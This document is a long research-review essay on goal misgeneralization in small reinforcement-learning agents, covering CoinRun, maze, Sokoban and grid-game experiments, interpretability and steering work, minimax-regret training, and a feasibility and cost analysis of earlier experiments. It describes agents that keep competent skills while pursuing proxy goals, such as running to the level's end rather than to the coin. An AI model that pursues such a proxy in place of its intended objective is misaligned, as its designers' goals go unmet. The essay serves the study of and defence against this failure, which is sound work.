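Another complaint is that the experimenters' own setup produced the result. They always placed the cheese in one corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. Langosco and colleagues partly concede this, writing that in CoinRun and the mazes the failure was unavoidable unless the network's inductive biases happened to match the designers' intentions.

But some of the results do not depend on perfect ambiguity. In keys and chests, and in the mazes where the cheese's position varied near the corner, the agents relied on proxies that did not exactly match the reward in training. Researchers can also create ambiguity by accident. The agent that followed its partner to the wrong spheres came from another team's project on how agents learn from one another, and Shah and colleagues say they found its failure "in the wild".

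Because the team looked for games with a suitable proxy, the complaint is a valid objection to using the results to estimate how often goal misgeneralization would occur in tasks that people chose for other reasons.

### Whether search matters

Hubinger and colleagues had tied inner alignment to networks that search for ways to achieve an objective. Langosco and colleagues state that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization". They regard such search as separate from goal misgeneralization, because an agent can misgeneralize its goal without searching, and a network that searches might have the right objective but pursue it by undesirable means. Their example is a prediction system that makes its own predictions come true.

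Shah and Mikulik had discussed this point in the comments on Barnett's keys-and-chests proposal. Mikulik doubted that the agent would count as a mesa-optimizer. Shah replied that he did not see why people should care about mesa-optimization specifically, since the argument for risk only requires that an agent's capabilities generalize and its objective does not. Mikulik answered that he had not meant to suggest otherwise, and that a successful experiment would be a good demonstration of an inner alignment failure either way.

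Hubinger put more weight on search. He thought it might make no sense to say that trained networks in general have objectives, but that it certainly made sense to say so of a network running a search.

Shah's view seems right as far as the definition of the failure goes. Orseau and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. One of its networks plays at a high level even without the program's tree search. A mechanical description of that network would be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is a short and useful description.

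Whether an agent uses search could still affect the extent of the failure. An agent that plans may find another route to the wrong goal when its usual one is blocked, whereas an agent with only learned reactions is more likely to get stuck. If the objective is in an identifiable part of the network, researchers might also be able to find and change it.

### Planning in Sokoban

When Hubinger proposed his maze experiment in September 2019, researchers already had a fairly small network that behaved as if it planned. In January of that year, *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) described agents for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push may make a level impossible to solve. The best-known network in the paper has memory and runs its layers three times before each move. It learned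 from rewards alone, with no built-in model of the game and no search procedure.

After a billion steps of training, this network solved 99% of unseen levels. It had trained with four boxes per level, and its performance fell by only 3.5% with seven. When Guez and colleagues gave their agents up to 10 extra steps at the start, during which they could compute but not move, the success rate on harder levels rose by about 5%. A program that searches would also benefit from more time. But this evidence was behavioural, and a large collection of good rules of thumb might have produced similar results.

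*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studied a network of this design with 1.29 million weights. The researchers trained simple statistical models, called probes, to predict the agent's future from the network's internal activity. One probe predicted which way the boxes would move with more than 90% accuracy up to 50 steps ahead. When the researchers edited the activity to indicate a different direction, the agent's move changed to match in 49% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted success in any of them. The agent also sometimes walked in circles early in a level, apparently to gain time, and its plan changed 60% faster while it did so.

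These researchers, from FAR AI, distinguished having a plan from searching for one. They defined search as producing several plans, estimating how well each would turn out, and picking the best. They found no estimate of a plan's value in the network and concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search in this sense.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used similar probes and found more signs of evaluation. The agent extended routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In one level, it first formed an appealing route, then replaced it with a longer one when the first proved impossible. Bush and colleagues could steer the agent by editing these plans.

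Later that year Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the process to particular weights. The network keeps a set of maps of the level, each tied to a direction. A high value on a square of a box map means that a box there will move in that map's direction. Certain weights extend a route one square at a time. Obstacles contribute negative values, which travel back along the route and erase it. Where two routes compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Wiping the stored contents of the 59 maps that hold routes reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%.

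Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer and that its objective differs harmlessly from the reward. In training, the agent lost 0.1 points for every step, but the values in the maps do not depend on a route's length. The agent still tends to choose short routes because they are the first to connect a box with a target.

There is strong evidence that this network plans, but it is more debatable whether it searches for plans that score well on an explicit objective, as Hubinger and colleagues required. It does compare routes and discard some of them. But it often keeps a route because it finished that one first, and fixed biases in the weights help to break ties, so it is hard to identify an objective that the network uses to score whole plans.

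The Sokoban agents made plans to do what their designers wanted. The CoinRun and maze agents pursued something else, but nobody has shown that they planned. Their network design may not have prevented planning, since the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues also reports a plan that affects behaviour in a residual network, the same broad type as the IMPALA network. The CoinRun agent probably had little need to learn to plan, because running and jumping are nearly always enough in that game.

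## Later experiments with small agents, 2022 to 2026

The 2021 CoinRun result came from one training algorithm, one network design and 100,000 levels. In 2022 Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different reinforcement learning algorithm (V-MPO), a network with added memory, and almost 100 million levels. The coin was always at the end of the level in training, and their agents again learned to run to the end. When the coin was in the middle, they typically ignored it.

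The 2021 agent could not remember a coin once it had left the screen. An agent with memory could have turned back for it, so the lack of memory was probably not the main cause of the failure.

Shah and colleagues also tested their agents with the coin made invisible. The average reward, over ten random seeds and 1,000 episodes, was nearly the same as with a visible coin, so the agents were collecting almost all of their coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues had found that their agent ran past somewhat fewer coins than expected from such a comparison, but they counted only the runs that ended at the wall. Reward is a cleaner measure because it directly reflects the number of coins collected, and by that measure the 2022 agents had no noticeable attraction to coins.

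### How much variety is enough

Shah and colleagues then widened the range of places where the coin could appear in training. A range covering only the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to collect coins from anywhere in the test levels.

The 2021 team had corrected most of the failure in a different way, by putting the coin anywhere in the level in 2% of the levels. Their unusual coin positions were rarer than those in the 2022 experiment but more spread out. Evidently, either kind of variety can work in CoinRun.

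In the maze, though, the 2021 agents kept heading for the corner even when the cheese moved around within a fairly large region near it. This may be because the maze agent sees the whole maze at once, so cheese in the lower left appears in a part of the picture where the agent has never seen cheese. The view in CoinRun follows the character, so a coin 80% of the way along a level looks much like a coin 30% of the way along, and learning to recognise a coin in one place may carry over more easily to other places. Nobody seems to have tested this, but an easy test would be to give a maze agent a view centred on itself.

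### When success changes the game

In the 2021 experiments, the researchers changed the game after training. Shah and colleagues later built two small grid games in which the agent's own actions change its situation.

The first has 14 by 14 squares, with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point for colliding with a monster. If it is carrying a shield, it loses no points, and the monster and one shield disappear. Shields earn nothing by themselves, so a good agent collects them while monsters remain and then switches to apples.

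One group of agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present, so an agent that always prefers shields does well. In 200-step test episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields they no longer needed. They collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes was enough to remove the problem.

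This resembles the useless keys in the 2021 game of keys and chests. The agents had earned points for apples and never for shields, so their experience contained the information they needed, but they still overvalued shields. Their behaviour fell somewhere between the intended goal and a pure preference for shields, which shows that an agent can misgeneralize partially.

In the second game the agent gets 1 point for chopping down a tree, on a grid that starts with ten. New trees grow at random, and they grow faster when there are more trees left. The chance of a new tree at each step is

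r = max(r_min, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11))

where n is the number of trees standing and r_min is one in a million. With nine trees the chance is about 29% per step, and with one tree it is about 9%. With none, a new tree takes a million steps on average.

The agent learned continuously, without resets or a separate test phase. At first it chopped so badly that getting better at chopping always increased its reward. It then became skilled enough to clear nearly all the trees in most of the 256 copies of the game, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to stop chopping when six or fewer trees remained. When the researchers set r_min to zero, the agent chopped down all the trees and could never recover.

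Shah and colleagues interpret the crash as goal misgeneralization, with "chop as fast as possible" as the wrong goal. It is a weaker example than the monsters. An agent that has never run out of trees may not have learned what happens when it does, which is hard to distinguish from having a wrong goal. Their definition also requires that a little tuning would bring out the right behaviour, but this agent took a long time to recover, partly because an empty grid gives it little reward to learn from.

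The agent that followed its partner to the wrong spheres is easier to classify because its input included its past rewards, so it could in principle have detected that following was losing it points. Shah and colleagues also turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map, which is an ordinary loss of skill. The team that built the agent suggested training it with a wider range of partners, including unreliable ones.

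More varied training is the obvious remedy in all these games, but designers have to know what to vary. Once the CoinRun agent has run past the coin, it is easy to see that the coin should have moved around in training. Shah and colleagues point out that it is hard to anticipate every relevant kind of variety beforehand. They suggest having the system represent several functions that fit the training data and ask a person when their outputs differ. The system might ask too often, though, because with enough functions some outputs will nearly always differ.

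### One bit from a person

In their 2023 paper *CoinRun*, Stuart Armstrong and four colleagues first trained a standard agent as the 2021 team had and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them.

For comparison, a crude program picked at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels, so a test score above 50% is no evidence that an agent is looking for coins.

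With 50,000 levels, luck in the choice of levels would typically shift the difference between the two scores by only about 0.3 percentage points, so the gap of 3.63 points is real. But the agent may not be pursuing the coin. The trained agent avoids monsters and pits, so it survives longer and passes more coins, as Armstrong and colleagues themselves suggest. In one level they watched, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Making the coin invisible, as Shah and colleagues did, is a better comparison because the agent's skill stays the same.

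Their own method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), works in several steps:

- The agent trains on ordinary levels, and the program stores pictures of situations that led to a reward and situations that did not.
- The agent explores 50 of the changed levels, mainly moving right, and saves the pictures from the first 50 steps of each. It gets no reward information there.
- ACE compares the new pictures with the old ones and produces two candidate reward functions. In this experiment, one corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
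- A person looks at one typical picture for each candidate and chooses between them. This gives the agent a single bit of information.
- The agent trains for another 100,000 steps on changed levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

There is also a "prudent" version that skips the human choice and maximizes the average of the two candidates.

| Player | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
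| Crude program that moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, with one human choice | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the best result as more than a fourfold improvement, but they are comparing each agent's lead over the crude program, which was 16.20 points for the new agent and 3.63 for the standard one. The new agent collected about a fifth more coins than the standard agent. It sometimes turned back for a coin that the standard agent left behind, so its behaviour changed in the right way.

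The claim in the paper's subtitle, that it solves goal misgeneralization, is too strong. The best agent still missed 28% of the coins, and there is no score for an agent trained on the changed levels with the real reward, so it is unclear how many of those misses came from a lack of skill. The prudent agent also has a harder task, because taking the coin ends the level. To satisfy both candidates, it would have to go to the end first and then come back.

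The most important step is producing the right two candidates, but the paper gives few details about it because ACE is proprietary. The method also needs pictures from the changed levels before the agent can adapt to them. That may be reasonable for a robot that can look around a new building for a while, but it wouldn't help if the first mistake were serious.

### Inside the maze agent

The CoinRun experiment did not show whether an agent that goes past its target fails to recognise it or recognises it but doesn't pursue it. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using one of the 2021 team's maze agents. The agent had trained with the cheese anywhere in the 5 by 5 squares at the upper right. Its network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights.

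The researchers ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 runs in which the maze had a "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate, and the cheese was outside the region where it appeared during training.

The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of cases, so it does not ignore cheese outside the corner. The agents trained with the cheese in the exact corner, or within 2 by 2 squares of it, did not pursue cheese outside the 5 by 5 region, which agrees with the 2021 team's report. Those trained with more varied positions seem to have learned something in between. They typically headed for the upper right and took the cheese if it was close enough to the route.

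Mini and colleagues could partly predict which the agent would choose. They used the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and in steps. A simple statistical model using these distances was right 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, so the model made a bit over a third fewer errors.

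The agent was less likely to go to the cheese when any of the three distances was larger. The effect of straight-line distance is odd for an agent that solves mazes well, because walls can make the path to nearby cheese long. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent is drawn to cheese it sees close by. They are less confident about this effect than about the effect of the number of steps, and it was missing or very small in several of the other agents they examined.

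They describe the network as pursuing several goals depending on the context. One could also describe it as having a single goal, such as a weighted mixture of reaching the cheese and reaching the corner, which would predict much the same behaviour here. Both descriptions are more accurate than saying the agent's only goal is to reach the upper right corner.

#### Finding the cheese in the network

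For each picture, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. About halfway through the network, these form 128 grids of 16 by 16, called channels, and each position in a grid corresponds roughly to a position in the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and found 11 that were active where the cheese was, even when the cheese was far from the training region.

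The researchers tested whether the agent used these channels by replacing their activations with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mainly the position of the cheese, but evidently some other information too.

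The researchers could also redirect the agent by editing its activations. Setting one activation out of 32,768 to a large positive value often made the agent walk to the corresponding spot in the maze and ignore the real cheese. This worked best for spots near the agent's usual route to the corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of locating cheese that the researchers did not find.

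A second method needed no knowledge of individual channels. The researchers ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, then subtracted the second set of activations from the first to get a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the agent played often made the agent behave as if there were no cheese. They made a "top-right vector" in a similar way, from a maze with an open path to the extreme top-right corner and the same maze without one. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to go to the corner.

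Adding the cheese vector did not make the agent more likely to go to the cheese, and subtracting the top-right vector did not make it less likely to go to the corner. Those are the changes someone would want in order to correct the agent, so the vectors could only make the misgeneralization worse.

The study is still quite informative about why the agent fails. The agent detects cheese in unfamiliar places but sometimes walks to the corner anyway, so an inability to see the cheese doesn't explain the failure in those mazes. This conclusion may not extend to the CoinRun agent, or even to the maze agent whose cheese never moved, because varying the cheese among 25 positions creates an incentive to learn to locate it that a single position does not.

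### Training for the worst case

To deal with wrong goals, Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed the training objective rather than editing a trained network. Their method does not require knowing the proxy beforehand.

Ordinary training maximizes average return over a fixed mix of levels, so it does little to correct an agent that goes wrong only in rare levels.

The alternative uses regret. If V(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ, the regret is how far that return falls short of the best possible return in the same level:

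G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where the maximum is over all policies π′. Suppose the coin is in an unusual place in one level out of a hundred, and an agent that ignores it loses a full point there. Its average regret is only 0.01, but its regret in the unusual level is 1. Minimax regret training tries to minimize the largest regret that an adversary could cause by choosing the levels. The adversary would choose the unusual level every time, and the agent would have to practise on it until it learned to get the coin.

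Some levels may be impossible, and an adversary that picked the levels with the lowest returns would pick those, even though there is nothing to learn from them. The regret in an impossible level is zero, because the best return is as low as any other agent's.

#### The two theorems

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove one result about each kind of training. Both results concern policies that come within ε of the best possible value of the training objective, since real training rarely reaches it. Returns lie between 0 and 1.

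Suppose the share of levels that distinguish the true goal from a rival goal is α during training and rises to β afterwards. A level distinguishes the two goals if some policy that is perfect for the rival goal scores more than C below the maximum on the true goal. In all other levels, any policy that is perfect for the rival goal is also perfect for the true one.

For ordinary training, by the theorem, if α is no larger than ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average return in training but afterwards pursues the rival goal perfectly and falls more than βC short on the true goal. For example, if α and ε are both 0.01, β is 1 and C is 0.9, a policy that training would accept can later lose more than 0.9 out of a possible 1 on the true goal.

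For minimax regret, any policy within ε of the best possible value is also within ε of the best return on the true goal after training, whatever the new mix of levels. The reasoning is short:

1. The policy can observe which level it is in, so there is a policy that plays every level perfectly. Its largest regret is zero.
2. A policy within ε of this optimum therefore has an expected regret of at most ε against every mix of levels the adversary could choose.
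3. The mix of levels after training is one of those, so the regret there is at most ε too.

The proof depends on strong conditions. The adversary must be able to choose every level the agent could later face, including those that expose the wrong goal. The reward must also be correct in those levels, which designers may find hard to ensure in situations they have hardly considered. The basic theorem assumes a perfect adversary, but the guarantee weakens only gradually if the adversary is imperfect. When the agent can't observe the whole level, the bound must allow for the regret that no policy could avoid.

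#### What happened in the grids

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small grid games and trained agents with PPO and a network based on IMPALA. In the first game, a piece of cheese is usually in the top left corner of a maze. In the second, it is usually on a dish. The third is a version of keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels but 10 keys and 3 chests in the test. The researchers varied the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy goal, from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

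With ordinary training, agents in the corner game and in keys and chests generalized correctly only when about 10% of training levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. In the dish game 1% was enough, and in the 2021 CoinRun experiments 2% had already helped a great deal. A share that works in one game may therefore do almost nothing in another.

The corner could be a more persistent proxy than the dish because an agent can find it without looking at any object, but the experiments don't test this.

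The researchers compared ordinary training with two approximations to minimax regret. One, a form of prioritized level replay, stores levels in which the agent's regret seems high and trains the agent on them. The other, ACCEL, also creates new levels by making small random changes to stored ones. Both methods require an estimate of regret, and therefore of the best possible return in each level. The practical estimate uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. For comparison, the researchers also used an exact value computed by a program that solves the level.

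In most cases the methods worked as intended. The adversary picked distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the original mix. In the corner game, every version generalized correctly when 1% of the original levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three games even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

Without the exact value, the methods performed worse. Each failed when the share of distinguishing levels was too low, because an adversary can't repeat a level it has not encountered. When no training level was distinguishing, the agents misgeneralized unless ACCEL's random changes could create such levels.

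In keys and chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. The test-like levels in that game have few chests, and an agent seldom gets a high return in them by chance. If the agent has never done well in a level, its best past return is low, so its estimated regret is low and the adversary chooses other levels. The agent then gets little practice in the levels where it needs it most. ACCEL's greater freedom to change levels seems to have made this worse, since it let the adversary move further from the test-like levels.

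This is a serious problem for harder tasks, where no program can compute the best possible return. The theorem suggests working on better estimates of regret and better ways of generating unusual situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention two other approaches. Starace (2023) gave agents written descriptions of the task to influence which goal they learned, and Trinh and colleagues (2024) studied agents that can detect an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert, with a penalty for asking.

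### What earlier training leaves behind

All of these agents trained for a single task. In May 2026, Brown and Young asked what happens when an agent learns one goal and then another, and whether the result is predictable.

Their mazes have 8 by 8 squares and contain an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The agent gains 1 point for reaching it and loses 0.1 for every other step. The network is the small Nature-CNN, with 4.8 million weights, and each stage of training lasts 3 million steps. Three colours and four shapes give 12 possible objects. The researchers trained one agent on each, then trained copies of each agent on a second object, either red or black. This gave 108 agents. Adding agents that had also seen a worthless second object in training brought the total to 298.

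For the test, the researchers used four colours and six shapes, including some that no agent had trained on as a goal. These make 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and they recorded which object it reached first.

An agent that had only ever looked for one object could have behaved erratically when faced with two unfamiliar ones. Mostly it didn't. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and predicted the agent's choices from

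P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

This formula requires an agent's preferences to be consistent with each other. If an agent picks A over B three times as often as the reverse, and B over C twice as often, it must pick A over C six times as often. The researchers calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. Excluding near-ties, they correctly predicted which option the agent picked more often in 89.73% of cases. Because the predictions are based on the agent's other choices, they show that its preferences are consistent, but not where they come from.

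Part of the explanation is that early goals persist. After the second stage, agents still valued the colour and shape of their first goal, even when the second goal had neither. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more strongly and learned less about the new feature.

Brown and Young offer a simple model of this. Suppose the agent assigns a value to each colour and shape, and the value of an object is the sum of the two. Training on an object changes only the values of that object's features, and stops when the object is valuable enough. The following example uses a target value of 2 and treats all features alike, which is simpler than the full model:

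- At first every feature has value 0. Training on a red cross raises red to 1 and cross to 1.
- The agent then trains on a red diamond. Red already contributes 1, so only 1 more is needed. The two features share it equally, which takes red to 1.5 and diamond to 0.5.
- Cross has stayed at 1 throughout.

This agent should prefer a blue cross to a blue diamond, even though it was most recently looking for diamonds. If it had trained on the two goals in the opposite order, it would prefer the diamond.

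In the full model, some features are easier to learn than others, and training on one can raise or lower the value of another. The model has 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents. Given only an agent's training history, it correctly predicts which of two objects the agent will favour in 79% to 88% of pairs, depending on how one treats episodes in which the agent reaches neither. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the behaviour of agents with two stages reasonably well.

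A version that used only the last stage did clearly worse, so earlier training matters. But a version that included both goals without their order did almost as well as the full model. The order can change the result in particular cases, as in the example, but it doesn't account for much of the variation overall.

Brown and Young trained each agent from only one random seed and used a single algorithm and network design, which limits what the study can establish. The rule they fitted for crosses and rings in a small maze might not transfer to other tasks, though predicting an agent's goal from its training history could be worth trying there.

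### Colour against shape again

In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour. The 2021 maze agent instead chose the yellow object of the wrong shape. Brown and Young attribute their result to the known tendency of convolutional networks to sort objects by shape in some image experiments. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 2021 network was convolutional too.

The size of the objects may matter more. A Procgen maze fits 25 by 25 squares into a picture 64 pixels wide, so each square is about 2.6 pixels wide, compared with 16 in Brown and Young's pictures. In two or three pixels, a star and a gem are hard to tell apart, but yellow and red are still easy to distinguish. If the 2021 colour maze used the usual Procgen picture, its agent may have relied on colour because the shapes were barely visible. Training the same network on larger pictures would test this.

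The contrast is also less sharp than it sounds, because the strength of a feature in the fitted model depends on the particular colour or shape. Cross has a strength of 8.9, and ring and plus both have 6.1. Blue (4.8) and red (4.5) are stronger than diamond (3.5). Black, at 1.6, is the weakest of the colours and shapes that agents were trained on as goals, perhaps because the walls are also black. By these numbers, an agent trained only on red diamonds should prefer a red plus sign to a blue diamond, and so choose by colour. The gem in the 2021 maze was probably more like a diamond than a cross.

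The 2023 case study of colour and shape suggests another explanation. An agent may detect its target through just one of the picture's three colour channels. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green. An agent that detected a yellow line by its green component would respond to a yellow gem but not to a red line, and would appear to choose by colour. An agent that used the red component would respond to both objects, and might then choose by shape. Which channel an agent uses can depend on the random seed.

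These explanations are compatible, and the existing experiments don't settle how much each contributes. But the experiments suggest that whether a network follows colour or shape may depend on the number of pixels in a gem, so it is doubtful that the question is a good one to ask about networks in general.

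## Whether the experiments could have been run before 2019

Almost everything the 2021 team used was at least a year old, and some of it was much older. The table lists when each item became public. Most of the dates come from the works cited by Langosco and colleagues and by Brown and Young.

| Ingredient | First public | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Nature-CNN | February 2015 | Small network, a possible substitute for IMPALA |
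| PPO | July 2017 | Training algorithm |
| V100 | 2017 | Processor for training |
| IMPALA network | February 2018 | Network in all four demonstrations |
| CoinRun, original version | December 2018 | Possible substitute for the Procgen version |
| Procgen | December 2019 | Source of all four games |
| PyTorch training code by Lee | 2020 | Starting point for the team's training program |

Only the items in the last two rows date from after 2018, and an older game and an older training program could have replaced them, at least for CoinRun. Without such substitutes, nobody could have run the experiments before 2020.

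### The game and its training program

CoinRun was public for only the last few weeks of 2018. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the code repository dates from 19 November, but outsiders may not have been able to see it then. Anyone outside OpenAI who wanted to move the coin before 2019 would have had to start almost as soon as the code was public.

Researchers would not have had to write much code. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues released CoinRun with a script that trains an agent using PPO. Their instructions give one-line commands for training on a chosen number of levels, testing the agent on new levels and watching it play. They recommend installing the package in a way that makes its files easy to change. The game compiles when a program loads it, so a researcher could edit the rule that places the coin and run the changed game straight away. The same package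 includes CoinRun-Platforms, which scatters coins around its levels and gave researchers an example of random placement to copy.

Some of these instructions may have been added later, but they require TensorFlow 1.12, a version of Google's machine learning library released in November 2018. The training script therefore probably dates from the game's release, and Lee's code was convenient but not necessary.

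The 2021 team also needed no new settings for PPO, since almost all of its settings match those Cobbe and colleagues published in their CoinRun paper. Both teams used the same discount factor, learning rate and entropy bonus, ran 256 copies of the game at once, and trained on each batch of play three times, split into eight minibatches.

The two versions of CoinRun differ slightly, since only the original has the squares that show the agent's speed. Cobbe and colleagues explain that an agent has to know its speed to play as well as possible. It can learn its speed from the squares, from several successive frames or from memory, but the 2021 agents had none of these.

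The original game may therefore have been better for the experiment. An agent that is given its speed should make fewer mistakes, and a wrong goal is easier to recognise in an agent that plays well. Agents can also learn to play the original game well enough from the number of levels the 2021 team used. For *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton's team trained two agents on 100,000 levels of the original game, and the agents completed 99.25% and 99.35% of new levels.

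### Mazes before CoinRun

Researchers could have run the maze experiments before CoinRun was released. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues published their study of procedurally generated mazes in April 2018, and other researchers had trained agents in random Minecraft mazes in 2016. Even without these, a programmer could have written a maze generator, since Procgen's Maze uses Kruskal's algorithm, which dates from 1956. To run the cheese experiment, a researcher would only have had to keep the goal in one corner during training and move it for the test.

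The agent would also have had to learn to solve new mazes. Results in the 2018 CoinRun paper for RandomMazes, a game also built with Kruskal's algorithm, suggest roughly how many training mazes that takes. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those but only 68% of new ones. Agents trained on 64,000 mazes solved 98.6% of those and 97.7% of new ones. A researcher who used too few mazes would mostly have seen agents get lost, but a generator can produce as many as needed.

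RandomMazes was close to the 2021 experiment, but its agents had a memory and saw only the 9 by 9 squares around them, while the 2021 agent saw the whole maze. An agent with the narrower view sees the goal only when the goal is nearby, so it might learn to look for the goal itself. Someone using RandomMazes in December 2018 might have had to change the view to get the same result.

It is less certain that an experiment in 2017 would have worked. PPO and Nature-CNN were public by July 2017, but the RandomMazes agents used the IMPALA network, which came out in February 2018. The best evidence that Nature-CNN would have worked comes from Brown and Young's 2026 agents, which used it with PPO and had consistent preferences after 3 million steps per stage.

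Those agents ran on modern code, in small mazes with large, clear objects. They also learned more from each step, because the program trained them on each batch of play ten times instead of three. Each stage of training had only 1.5% as many steps as a 2021 run, but about a twentieth as much data when these repetitions are counted. None of this required an algorithm or network that was unavailable in 2017. But a researcher in 2017 would have had to find settings that worked, and the 2026 result does not show how long that would have taken.

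### What a run would have cost

Amazon began renting out V100s in late 2017 for about $3 an hour. At that price, and at the 30 hours that each of the 2021 runs took, the costs would have been:

- One run: 30 hours, or $90.
- One run for each of the four demonstrations: 120 hours, or $360.
- The first experiment with randomly placed coins, which compared five shares of such levels, at one run per share: 150 hours, or $450.
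- The same five shares with ten random seeds each: 1,500 hours, or $4,500.

A run of 200 million steps in 30 hours is about 1,850 steps a second. The software of 2018 may have been slower, but even at a third of that speed a single run would have cost $270. The largest of these experiments would have been expensive for a student paying personally, but a single demonstration would have been affordable.

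A researcher could also have tried the idea on a smaller scale first. At the speed of the 2021 runs, 3 million training steps take 27 minutes and cost less than $1.50. Testing also takes little time and money, because the agent only has to play. A thousand CoinRun levels of at most 1,000 steps each take at most a million steps, or about nine minutes at the same speed.

The number of arithmetic operations is a way to compare these runs with the large projects of the time. At its peak, a V100 can do about 125 trillion operations a second of the kind that neural networks use most. One run therefore needed at most

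30 × 3,600 × 125 × 10¹² ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations

The true figure must be lower, since no training program keeps the processor at its peak the whole time. In 2018 OpenAI estimated that training AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, took over 10²³ operations. That is roughly ten thousand times the upper limit for a 2021 run. Laboratories had been running far larger reinforcement learning experiments than this one since at least 2017.

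Even the CoinRun paper was a much bigger project than the 2021 demonstration. Its main experiment trained 90 agents (nine training sets, two networks and five repetitions) for 256 million steps each, or about 23 billion steps in total, as many as 115 of the 2021 runs. The agents for CoinRun-Platforms took another 48 billion steps. The group that made the game already had trained agents, so it could have added one more test with almost no extra computation.

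The experiments did not require a V100. A researcher with an older, slower graphics card could have run the same calculations in a week or two.

### The published agent

These calculations show that someone could have trained a suitable agent on the original game, but not that the agent would have run past the coin. The 2021 team provided the most direct evidence of that when they put the trained agent OpenAI had published with *Understanding RL Vision* in their own modified game. Like their own agents, it went to the end of the level unless it happened to hit the coin on the way.

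As Jacob Hilton pointed out, this agent had trained on the original version of CoinRun. It trained for ten times as long as a 2021 run, and its network was simpler than the one in the 2021 experiments, with only five convolutional layers. So an agent could learn to run to the end without Procgen or Lee's code, and much more training on ordinary levels did not remove this behavior.

The missing speed squares weaken this test too. The network's coin-detecting feature also responded to one of these squares, so their absence might have affected how the agent reacted to coins.

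The missing squares probably do not explain the result. The 2021 team's own agents had trained without them and behaved the same way, and the published agent was still skilled enough to reach the end. A cleaner test would move the coin in the original game and keep the squares. The agent's weights are public, so this would still be easy.

The published agent does not prove that an agent with this fault existed before 2019, because *Understanding RL Vision* does not say when it was trained. One footnote suggests that it was not among the first CoinRun agents. The original game had one action that did nothing, but the team's copy had three, because developers had added two buttons for use in other games, so the copy was probably later than the first release. The article's code repository dates from 14 November 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms. The agent was most likely trained in 2019 or 2020.

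The agents in the CoinRun paper are better candidates for a 2018 example. They learned the original game with nearly the same settings as the 2021 agents, and the best completed about 98% of new levels. At least some of them would probably have failed to go after a coin in an unusual place, but nobody seems to have reported testing this.

### What was possible and what was convenient

The four demonstrations needed different amounts of preparation. In the next table, "possible" means that the algorithm and a suitable network were public and that a researcher could have built or changed the game. "Convenient" means that a suitable game was available and needed only small changes.

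| Demonstration | Possible from | Convenient from |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun with the coin moved | December 2018 | December 2018 |
| Maze with the cheese moved | Probably July 2017, more safely February 2018 | December 2019, or December 2018 with changes to RandomMazes |
| Maze with colour against shape | Probably July 2017, more safely February 2018 | December 2019 |
| Keys and chests | February 2018, if someone had thought of the game | December 2019 |

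CoinRun came with its own training script, so someone could have run the experiment in the last few weeks of 2018, but only if they already had the idea when the game came out. It is more reasonable to say that the experiment was easy from the beginning of 2019. The team released its preprint in May 2021, a little under two and a half years later.

A researcher could in principle have built a similar platform game before OpenAI did, but designing one varied enough to teach general skills and easy enough for an agent to master takes a lot of work. The existing Sonic levels would not have been a good substitute because they rewarded the agent for moving right.

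The case for an earlier date is stronger for mazes. A grid maze is much easier to program than a platform game, and an agent that goes to an empty corner shows the same failure. If the experiment became feasible in February 2018, it could have been run more than three years before the preprint. The colour experiment needed little more than the corner experiment, just two kinds of object and a way to draw them clearly.

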